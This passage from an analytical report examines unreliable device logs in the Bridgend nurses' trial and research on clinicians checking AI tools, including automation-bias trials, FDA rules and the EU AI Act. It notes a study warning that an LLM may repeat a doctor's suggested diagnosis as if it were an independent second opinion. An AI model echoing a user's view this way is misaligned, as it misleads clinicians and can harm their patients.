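| Docking the meter | The meter could be on another ward, under repair or lost; one file showed a gap of four years between a test and its transfer |
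| Sorting the results | The system rejected results after a change in a computer's network address, or if the patient's identity was invalid |
| Correcting rejected results | Somebody had to do this by hand, and could alter or delete data |
| Passing results to the patient's record | Phillip Starling, an expert from the research organisation ECRI, did not know whether this step was reliable |

The witnesses disagreed about docking. Abbott's scientist said that if a nurse interrupted an upload, the meter would not mark the results as sent and would give her instructions. Thimbleby says that the meter did not wait for the database to confirm receipt of the results.

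Nurses often scanned their own card twice instead of the patient's barcode, which could be difficult to read. The meter accepted this and gave a correct glucose reading, but the system rejected the result because it could not match it to a patient. Thimbleby counted about 700 of these double scans, recorded under 200 staff identities, a quarter of all the staff identities in the database. The prosecution planned to present the practice as evidence of bad character. Starling thought it could explain why tests had "disappeared", and found this more credible than a faulty meter. The hospital could have set up the system to require a valid patient identity, but had not.

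### The folder that came to light during the trial

The experts first received a selective export from PrecisionWeb containing 130,978 glucose readings. Starling had asked for the whole database, which he considered fundamental to his analysis, but did not get it. Shortly before the hearing, the prosecution supplied a disc it described as the entire system. Starling compared it with the export and found no discrepancies.

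Neither contained the reject folder. The prosecution had served that folder early in the case, but nobody had recognised its importance. After prosecuting counsel produced it during the hearing, Starling and Thimbleby spent two days examining it together.

They found 18,546 rejected tests, but this did not help the nurses because none matched the missing readings. However, the file names suggested that somebody had deleted many of the files, and there were empty files of a kind that the system did not allow. The timing of the rejected tests was also odd. Accepted tests followed the number of patients, with dips in August and at Christmas, while rejected tests stopped for long periods and then briefly rose to almost twice the number of accepted ones. The two experts agreed that the folder had lost significant amounts of data.

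Nick Reece, a support specialist from Abbott, worked on the system in 2013, before anyone copied the data for the case. The server was underpowered and needed regular restarts. He moved some rejected results back into the main database and searched for particular staff identities. He didn't know about the investigation and kept no notes. In court he could not remember which identities he had searched for or whether he had found them.

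Thimbleby writes that Reece deleted the missing data, but the judge made no such finding. Thimbleby also quotes a long passage from the ruling, including the suggestion that the missing files may have been "simply deleted", but most of the passage is the judge's summary of the defence barrister's argument. The evidence supports only the conclusion that data had disappeared and nobody could establish what it was or who had removed it.

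### Why the judge excluded the evidence

Judge Crowther compared the system to a stream that divided in two. One branch led to a tank, which represented PrecisionWeb. The other led to an open pool, which represented the reject folder, and water could evaporate or seep away from it. Even if the prosecution had copied PrecisionWeb accurately, it could not show what had once been in the reject folder. A missing reading might never have been uploaded, or the system might have rejected it and then lost it.

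The judge excluded the database searches under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which allows a court to keep out unfair prosecution evidence. He ruled that the searches would encourage the jury to draw a conclusion that the evidence could not support. The prosecution had suggested that the jury could weigh the experts' opinions for itself, but he called this "unrealistic and faintly desperate" because the subject was so technical and the experts largely agreed.

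The ruling did not cover the meters, which both experts thought were probably reliable. The judge said the prosecution could continue if it regarded the meters as a complete and accurate record of the ward's tests, but the prosecution offered no evidence. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Computers make mistakes, lose data and mangle things*, the judge then directed the jury to find the nurses not guilty.

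The meters may have been a poor basis for a trial. Thimbleby found that the police had missed at least two meters docked by staff on the ward during the relevant period. Nurses borrowed meters from other wards, and the hospital apparently kept no inventory. So the nurses were properly acquitted, but the case did not establish that they had taken the readings.

### The guilty pleas and the disciplinary hearing

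Three other nurses had already pleaded guilty, and they were still sentenced after the trial collapsed. Thimbleby says some received community service and others went to prison. The Independent's *Two nurses jailed for neglect after faking patients' blood glucose test results* reports prison terms of four and eight months.

Three nurses had pleaded guilty, so no court tested the computer evidence against them as Judge Crowther tested it in Cardiff. Their pleas are serious evidence against them, because a nurse ought to know whether she has invented a reading. But months afterwards she may not remember each test, and if a database appears to prove her guilt, she or her lawyer could conclude that she has no defence. The ruling does not show that this happened to these three.

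The hospital also resumed disciplinary proceedings against one nurse, using the same data. It argued that an internal hearing needs less proof than a criminal court, and concluded from the database that she had not done nine tests for one patient.

A lower standard of proof does not solve the problem, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often the system lost genuine readings. A missing reading would be strong evidence that a nurse had invented it if the system lost 1 in 1,000, but very weak evidence if it lost half. If the two sets of data cover the same period and do not overlap, they suggest that the system rejected about 1 result in 8 (18,546 ÷ (18,546 + 130,978) = 12.4 percent). Investigators could still search the rejected results left in the folder, but they did not know how many were missing.

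Nine missing readings look far worse than one, but that can be misleading. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the system lost 1 genuine reading in 8:

- If each loss was independent, the chance of losing all nine would be (1/8)⁹, or about 1 in 134 million.
- If the nine readings were in one batch and the system lost whole batches, the chance would be 1 in 8.

The second assumption may be closer to the truth, since a meter uploads many results at once and a change of network address could make the system reject them all. Thimbleby argues that the data had no value even for a disciplinary hearing. It was at best weak evidence, and the hospital needed other evidence for its finding, such as a witness or a complete set of meters.

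### When a log helps the operator or the patient

Device records are still worth checking despite these cases. Somebody who invents glucose readings for stroke patients endangers them, and the patients may be unable to tell anyone that the test never took place. The paper notes cannot expose the fraud because the suspected nurse wrote them. A meter that stores its own results provides a second record, and a discrepancy between the two deserves an investigation. Thimbleby points out that if the hospital had abolished paper, nobody would have noticed the problem with its computers.

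Logs can also protect staff. IADC's *Hidden Gems Digital Evidence for Defending MedMal Claims*, written for lawyers who defend malpractice cases, says that digital records can establish what treatment a patient received, who altered a record and how a device was working at the time. These records often give a more accurate account than memory alone. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) advises experts to analyse audit trails alongside the primary records, because audit trails can support or contradict a witness's memory. If a nurse says she gave a drug at three o'clock, a complete pump log could confirm it.

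A device log is better evidence that something happened than that nothing did. An entry for a test at three o'clock is hard to explain unless somebody used the meter, but a missing entry proves little unless the log is known to be complete.

### Tests a record should pass

A court or employer should be able to answer the following questions before using a device record against an operator. The answers for Bridgend show how much information was missing in that case.

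| Question | Answer in Bridgend |
|---|---|
| Does the record include rejected, failed and deleted entries? | The first two sets of data omitted the reject folder, which had itself lost data |
| Can anyone trace the copy back to the original? | The police added digital signatures only after copying spreadsheets, so these could not reveal earlier changes |
| Did the system log every manual correction? | Reece kept no notes and could not recall the details |
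| How often does the system lose or alter a genuine entry? | Nobody knew |
| Does the entry identify the person who used the device? | The database had 80 more staff identities than names, and nurses could have borrowed cards |
| Did someone independent test the equipment under realistic conditions? | Abbott tested the meters; Starling analysed them further but did not have the full hospital system |
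| Did the defence receive all the data early enough to examine it? | The experts first saw the reject folder during the trial |

When a key bounce is suspected, the pump log must also record the physical key presses, not just the number the software derived from them. Even a perfect copy of a log that shows only 366 can't help determine whether the nurse pressed 6 twice or the key bounced.

No hospital record will pass every test perfectly. A small gap matters little if other evidence agrees with the record, as it did in Edmonton, but much more when the record is the only evidence against a nurse.

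### The English presumption that computers work correctly

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section, and the courts returned to an older common-law presumption that machines work properly. If the defence produces evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

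The presumption means that courts don't need to hear from an engineer about every routine record, such as a phone bill. But it leaves the defendant to take the first step in challenging a record, and the defendant may know nothing about the system and have no access to it. Judge Crowther did not mention the presumption in his ruling, but the trial shows how hard that first step can be. The defence needed a professor of computer science, a folder that everyone had overlooked and two weeks of investigation after the jury had been sworn in. A nurse who pleaded guilty before that investigation would have had little chance of learning that the database was unreliable.

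A court may presume that a pump worked, but the prosecution still has to prove what the nurse did and that it was a crime. In ITNOW, Thimbleby overstates this rule by claiming that the law presumes the user caused the error if the device has a CE mark, which shows that it meets European requirements. In practice, though, presuming that the pump worked can bring a court close to concluding that the nurse caused the error when the only two explanations are a faulty pump and a careless nurse.

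The presumption attracted much wider criticism after the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors used records from the faulty Horizon accounting system against people who ran local post offices. Parliament quashed hundreds of the resulting convictions in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases, and it was still in force when the call closed in April.

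## Clinicians asked to check the output of AI tools

*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ analysis (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), uses a thyroid case to show what doctors face when they have to check an AI tool's output. An endocrinologist sees a nodule on ultrasound that she takes for a harmless cyst, but the tool marks it as highly suspicious of cancer. If she accepts the output, her patient may go through a biopsy he does not need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure him and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, she has delayed his cancer treatment and may be liable.

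The endocrinologist is better placed than the nurses in Bridgend, who learned about the missing readings from investigators. She can read an ultrasound image, and she knows about the disagreement while she can still act on it. But she can't tell from the disagreement whether she or the tool is wrong. A physicist in Panama who had calculated the treatment time and got half the printed figure would have known that the software was wrong, because the calculation has one right answer. The endocrinologist has two opinions about a nodule and needs a biopsy or a long wait to find out which is right. Accepting the output is also less work than overriding it, which gives an unsure doctor a reason to defer to the tool.

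Under the "clinician in the loop" approach, a clinician must review an AI tool's output before it affects care. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. The approach assumes that doctors can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of software whose workings they cannot see. In a Lancet viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further and call this oversight symbolic, because time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce it to a cursory approval.

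Both articles rely on argument, but experiments can test their central claim. The results will probably depend on the tool, since some tools give the clinician much more to check than others.

### What a clinician can compare an output with

| What the clinician has | Errors she can find with it | Errors she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The image or the patient | A misreading, if she can interpret the image herself | A fault in the image, or a scan of the wrong patient |
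| Her own judgement, formed beforehand | Any case in which she and the tool disagree | A mistake that both of them make |
| An explanation from the tool | Reasoning that conflicts with the patient's notes or with medical knowledge | A plausible argument for a wrong answer |
| A confidence score | Cases in which the tool is unsure | Errors the tool makes with high confidence |
| Nothing | None | All |

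A radiologist who reads the same scan as the tool has an independent check of its interpretation but not of its data.

A risk score can be difficult for a clinician to check. Suppose a tool in an emergency department puts a patient's chance of deteriorating at 20 percent and does not show how it arrived at the number. The doctor can examine the patient and form an impression, but cannot recalculate the score. The patient's outcome won't show whether the score was right either, because a patient with a 20 percent risk may deteriorate or recover.

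Someone with many patients' records can check the score. Of 100 patients with a score of 20 percent, about 20 should deteriorate. If the true risk is half that, only about 10 will, and the chance of seeing 10 or fewer if the score were correct is less than 1 percent. So the hospital could discover that the score was double the true risk, while the doctor at the bedside could use it for months without noticing.

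Lawton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system recommends treatment for diabetes. The system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, but the clinician may not know this, because she knows nothing about the data its developers trained it on and could not tell from a single recommendation.

Clinicians also seem likely to defer more to AI tools whose output is harder to verify. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, this bias increases as an output becomes harder to corroborate.

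Large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also fail to give clinicians an independent opinion. A doctor might type in her suspected diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the danger that the model repeats her view as though it came from a separate analysis. She would then take the agreement as confirmation. The nurses in the Australian hospital weakened their double checks in the same way when the first nurse told the second what to expect.

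### The TruDi reports and a surgeon's display

Surgeons who operate deep inside the head may depend on a screen to show them where their instruments are. The TruDi Navigation System provides this display for ear, nose and throat surgeons. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate a path between two points.

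Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, examined what happened after the change. In the system's first three or so years on the market, before the change, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments.

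The FDA has not confirmed the reports, which often lack detail, and more than one report can describe the same event. The reports can't establish that AI made the system less safe. Without knowing how many operations were performed, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from wider use.

Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued in Texas. One alleges that Acclarent's system "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not see the records or verify the allegations in either lawsuit. Acclarent denies the claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. The same surgeon performed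 both operations, so the cases are weaker evidence about the device than two with different surgeons would be.

If the allegation is true, the surgeon, like the Therac-25's operators, was relying on a false report from the machine. In principle he could have touched a point he could see and compared its position with the one shown on the screen, but a match there would not have guaranteed that the screen was correct deeper in.

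FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) confirms that the display could be wrong in one configuration. In September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using two models of curette, a scraping instrument, with one version of the software because the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. The possible consequences included damage to the base of the skull. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change". The recall doesn't settle the lawsuits, because the FDA's record does not mention AI and the lawsuits concern operations in which surgeons inflate a balloon in the sinus.

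Reuters also found at least 16 reports that heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to detect abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one event. It told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents, and told Reuters that some involved problems with the display of data. A bad display can confuse a user, so these could be two descriptions of the same fault, although only the first suggests that the user made a mistake.

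### Physicians who received wrong advice on purpose

Injury reports seldom show what a clinician could have noticed. In an experiment, though, researchers know which advice is wrong because they inserted the errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

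Physicians given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. If the three flawed cases accounted for all of it, the second group lost about 28 points on each. But everyone in the trial had AI advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that unaltered recommendations gave the first group, and the result does not show how either group would have done without it.

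An earlier study of mammograms, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The researchers made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

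| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the image and the training to read it, so they were about as well equipped to catch an error as a clinician can expect to be. Yet even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when it was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have known which radiologists could catch a wrong suggestion.

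Distrust is not enough to protect a clinician either. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The pilot contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and more on it when it was correct than when it was incorrect. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, which may explain the difference.

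An AI tool's error can distort the evidence that clinicians would use to detect it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to an effective drug, and physicians decided how many doses to give patients. Most physicians gave the misclassified patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. A doctor who treats one group more intensively will probably see more of that group improve, so the wrong classification appears correct.

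The planted errors in these experiments were far more common than errors should be in a tool that a hospital has tested. They affected half the cases for one group in Pakistan and 30 percent of the later mammograms. In practice, clinicians will therefore meet wrong outputs less often, but they may miss a larger share of them. AHRQ, the American healthcare research agency, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs. But they may also take more care when a real patient could be harmed.

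### Whether explanations help clinicians find errors

In a 2023 randomised study in JAMA, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from a systematically biased AI model. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the model's predictions did not remove the effect. Developers often propose explanations as the remedy, so that clinicians can look for flaws in how the tool reached a diagnosis.

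In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with a diagnosis from GPT-4. The GPT-4 diagnosis came in one of three formats: by itself, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The researchers neither added errors to GPT-4's output nor removed the ones it made.

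Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses do not support that explanation well:

| Format of the advice | How often GPT-4 was right | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
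|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

The two figures in each row are for correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for some of the benefit. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but not when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The comparison is rough because the formats were wrong on different cases. Still, the experiment is better evidence that reasoning improves the result than that it helps radiologists notice mistakes.

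The radiologists who saw the list of five were the most likely to agree with a wrong first choice. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives ought to encourage a radiologist to consider them.

An explanation has the same weakness as the diagram of the shielding blocks in Panama. The system that made the error also produces the material for checking it. A citation to a textbook or guideline should be better, because somebody else wrote the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

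When physicians judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent when none did. But the published percentages imply that CORA was wrong on about 24 of the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, and that 11 of those wrong answers seemed to have a supporting source.

The dangerous cases were the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. When the physician saw no supporting citation, she kept her correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When she thought a citation supported CORA, she kept her answer in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a physician who already doubted her answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's. Even so, the result suggests that a source can mislead a careful reader when it seems to support the wrong conclusion.

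### Training, warnings and a first opinion

The Pakistani physicians followed bad advice despite their training. Both groups in the trial had the training, so we can't tell whether it helped. The mammography study suggests that skill in reading the image matters more than training, although it did not compare the two. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 university students played clinicians. A warning reduced their tendency to adopt the AI's bias, but they were classifying coloured cells for an invented disease, so the result may not carry over to doctors.

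A warning about the particular case is more useful than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and the average rating from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

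The traffic light was a partly independent check, since at most one of the three models could have come from ChatGPT's own family. However, the researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no reason to expect the three models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could be green. Researchers should repeat the trial with errors ChatGPT makes itself before a hospital depends on this method.

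Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer ought to help, for the same reason that a second nurse should calculate a pump's rate before looking at the first nurse's figure. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of people matching faces, cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces reliance on wrong advice. The evidence from medicine is thinner. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But that result concerns overall diagnostic performance, which can improve even if physicians get no better at catching the AI's errors.

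All of CORA's users answered first, and in 17 of the 48 cases they still abandoned a correct answer when CORA was wrong. Answering first lets clinicians see when they disagree with the tool, but they must then decide whether to trust their own answer or the tool's, as the endocrinologist had to.

### When clinicians and AI do well together

The experiments with planted errors do not measure the benefits of correct advice, and some studies of more realistic errors found little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 1 in 44), and only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. Diagnoses improved with the model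 more often than they got worse. This is far better than the mammography result, and it came from a real model with a realistic error rate.

A trial with real patients also found no sign that specialists copied a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by specialists with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. But the notes would also have been similar if the specialists had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show what they would do if its assessment were wrong.

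It is harder to show that a clinician and an AI tool do better together than either does alone. The CORA study gives enough detail to work this out for 736 decisions:

- The physicians were right in 521 before they saw CORA's answer (70.8 percent).
- After they saw it, they were right in 608 (82.6 percent).
- CORA was right in 644 (87.5 percent).
- Either the physician or CORA was right at the start in 692 (94.0 percent).

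The physicians gained a lot from CORA, but they would have scored higher still by copying all its answers. When only one of them was right at the start, it was CORA in 171 cases and the physician in 48, so a physician who stood by her own answer was usually making a mistake. The physicians had no reliable way of knowing when to trust themselves. If they had, they could have corrected CORA in those 48 cases, and the two together would have been right 94 percent of the time, which is better than either alone.

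*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to an LLM and 74 percent for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

### The case for letting a tool act alone

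*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 perspective in JAMA by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues, argues from such findings that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it is likely to make the results worse. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the four expect AI of this kind to be ready for some medical work by 2030, and perhaps for much of it. One of the four, Vinod Khosla, has an investment firm, which hosts the article's opening on its website, so he may have a financial interest in the answer.

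The CORA figures support their reasoning, at least for multiple-choice questions. But the argument depends on average accuracy in tests where somebody else has already gathered the facts. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who use it, but points out that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. An average can also hide a rare, severe fault. The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before the first overdose there.

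The American Medical Association replied that doctors must remain in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Patients' wishes matter, but his question does not address whether a doctor would catch the LLM's mistakes.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the idea that physicians bear final responsibility fits modern medicine badly. He said in an interview with Michigan Law that clinicians are often ineffective overseers because they lack time, come to defer to a machine that usually does well, and in many cases trained before clinicians were taught to look for AI errors.

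Experts who can check the output may also be unavailable. One of the main attractions of medical AI is that it could bring specialist care to places without specialists. If a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, a clinic without one gains nothing. A rule that requires expert review will therefore leave some patients with no care at all, even if the experts are good at checking. The experiments do not measure this effect, since every participant was there to do the checking.

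Price wants hospitals to specify the job of any clinician who remains in the loop, rather than simply remove the clinician. A doctor can be good at explaining a result kindly to a patient without being able to check whether it is correct. For the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he proposes that developers test tools with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts then audit random samples of the tools' work.

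Random sampling would address one weakness of the audits in Panama, which tested only ordinary treatments. If auditors had picked 50 of the institute's 478 charts at random and recalculated the doses by hand, the sample would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 28 overdosed patients. Detecting very rare errors requires larger samples. If auditors find no errors in 300 random cases, they can be 95 percent confident only that the tool is wrong less than about 1 percent of the time.

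Audits usually happen after treatment, so they protect later patients rather than those whose cases are sampled. That may be acceptable for a tool whose mistakes are small or reversible, but it would not have been for the Therac-25, because a single exposure could kill. Audits also need staff, and Price notes that many smaller hospitals cannot afford to test AI tools, which is why the task falls to their clinicians.

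The auditors would also need to know the right answers. Biopsies would reveal the thyroid tool's false alarms, but few doctors would order a biopsy for a nodule that the tool and the endocrinologist both classified as harmless. To find the cancers the tool missed, auditors would have to ask specialists to reread the images without seeing its output, or follow the patients for years.

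## American and European rules on who must check the software

The law limits a hospital's freedom to decide whether a clinician reviews each output of an AI tool. In the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation if a clinician is able to review its recommendations. The European Union treats most medical AI as high-risk and requires developers to design it so that people can oversee it. Leveson's rule suggests asking whether each law makes a person responsible for checking, and whether it requires anyone to give that person the information, tools and time to do so.

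### The American exemption for software a clinician can review

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Decision-support software helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the four conditions it must meet to qualify:

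- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
- The developer intends her to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, and does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

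The fourth condition lets a doctor's judgment substitute for the regulator's, on the theory that the FDA need not examine software whose advice she can judge for herself, but it doesn't require her to check anything. Software that advises patients directly cannot qualify, because its advice doesn't go through a professional. The thyroid tool cannot qualify either, because it analyses an ultrasound image. Software that turns a patient's scans into a radiotherapy plan also remains a device, even if a professional reviews every plan.

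The wording concerns what the developer intends, and not how often professionals find errors.

### A kidney treatment list and a mammogram tool

The FDA published its current interpretation of the four conditions as nonbinding guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state its intended users and patients and the data it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or corrupted data.

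Software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. The FDA does not define an urgent decision, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises this omission. The FDA's examples give some idea of what counts as urgent. A sepsis alarm fails the condition. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape FDA enforcement, unless it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

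Two of the FDA's examples show what it expects when there is no urgency:

| | Treatment options for kidney failure: passes | Follow-up options after a mammogram: fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data about the patient | Identified, with a note of anything missing | Not adequately disclosed |
| Basis of the recommendation | Named clinical guidelines, with information on the studies behind them | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, without details of how independent the validation data were |
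| Connection to this patient | How she matches the criteria in the guidelines | Nothing about which variables mattered most |

The mammogram tool reads the radiologist's report rather than the image, so it fails only the fourth condition. The FDA therefore regulates it as a device, though it may still be accurate and legal to sell.

Two other examples are even more alike. Both tools rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool passes because it gives the doctor the full studies, shows which ones best match her patient, and lists the drugs' warnings. The depression tool fails because it doesn't provide this material, so its developer could apparently make it pass by adding the material, without changing any recommendations.

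### What a review of the basis can reveal

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation can expose some errors, but it is not the same as being able to detect an error. The information the FDA asks for would help with some faults much more than others:

| What has gone wrong | What the doctor could find from the recommended information |
|---|---|
| A test result is missing | The gap, if the software reports it |
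| The guideline is out of date | Its date or version, which she can compare with the current one |
| The software has applied the guideline wrongly | The mistake, if she works through the criteria herself |
| The patient differs from those in the validation study | The difference, if the description of the study is detailed enough |
| A machine-learning model is wrong about this particular patient | Usually nothing |

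The last row is the most troubling for AI tools. If the documentation reports that a model was right in 95 percent of validation cases, a doctor can expect about 1 recommendation in 20 to be wrong but cannot tell from it which ones. Even software with a simple, published method can miscalculate, as happened in Panama, and only a separate calculation or a measurement will reveal the error.

The third condition also depends on the untested idea that a list of options leaves more room for judgement than a single answer. The FDA accepts lists more readily, although it does not intend to enforce the rules against software that gives a single answer when only one option is clinically appropriate. But in the GPT-4 experiment, radiologists who saw a list were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice.

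The American rule covers information better than the other two parts of a means of detection. It addresses time by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption, but for other decisions it relies on the developer's expectations. In the kidney example, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The hospital decides how many patients she sees in an hour, and the exemption does not depend on that number.

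### What Article 14 asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), an AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. This includes the vast majority of AI medical devices, but may exclude some simple ones that manufacturers certify themselves.

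The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

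| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in a hospital | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A doctor knows that a diabetes tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups | A wrong output may look like any other |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A radiologist knows that she may defer to a suggested rating | She may defer to it anyway |
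| Interpret the output correctly | A doctor understands what a 20 percent risk means | The true risk may be 10 percent |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An endocrinologist decides against a biopsy | She may override a correct output |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A nurse halts an automated infusion | The harm may come before she can act |

Only the first item directly concerns finding errors. Clinicians need the power to override, but having it gives them no reason to use it. The Therac-25's operators could have declined to press "P", but they had no sign that they should.

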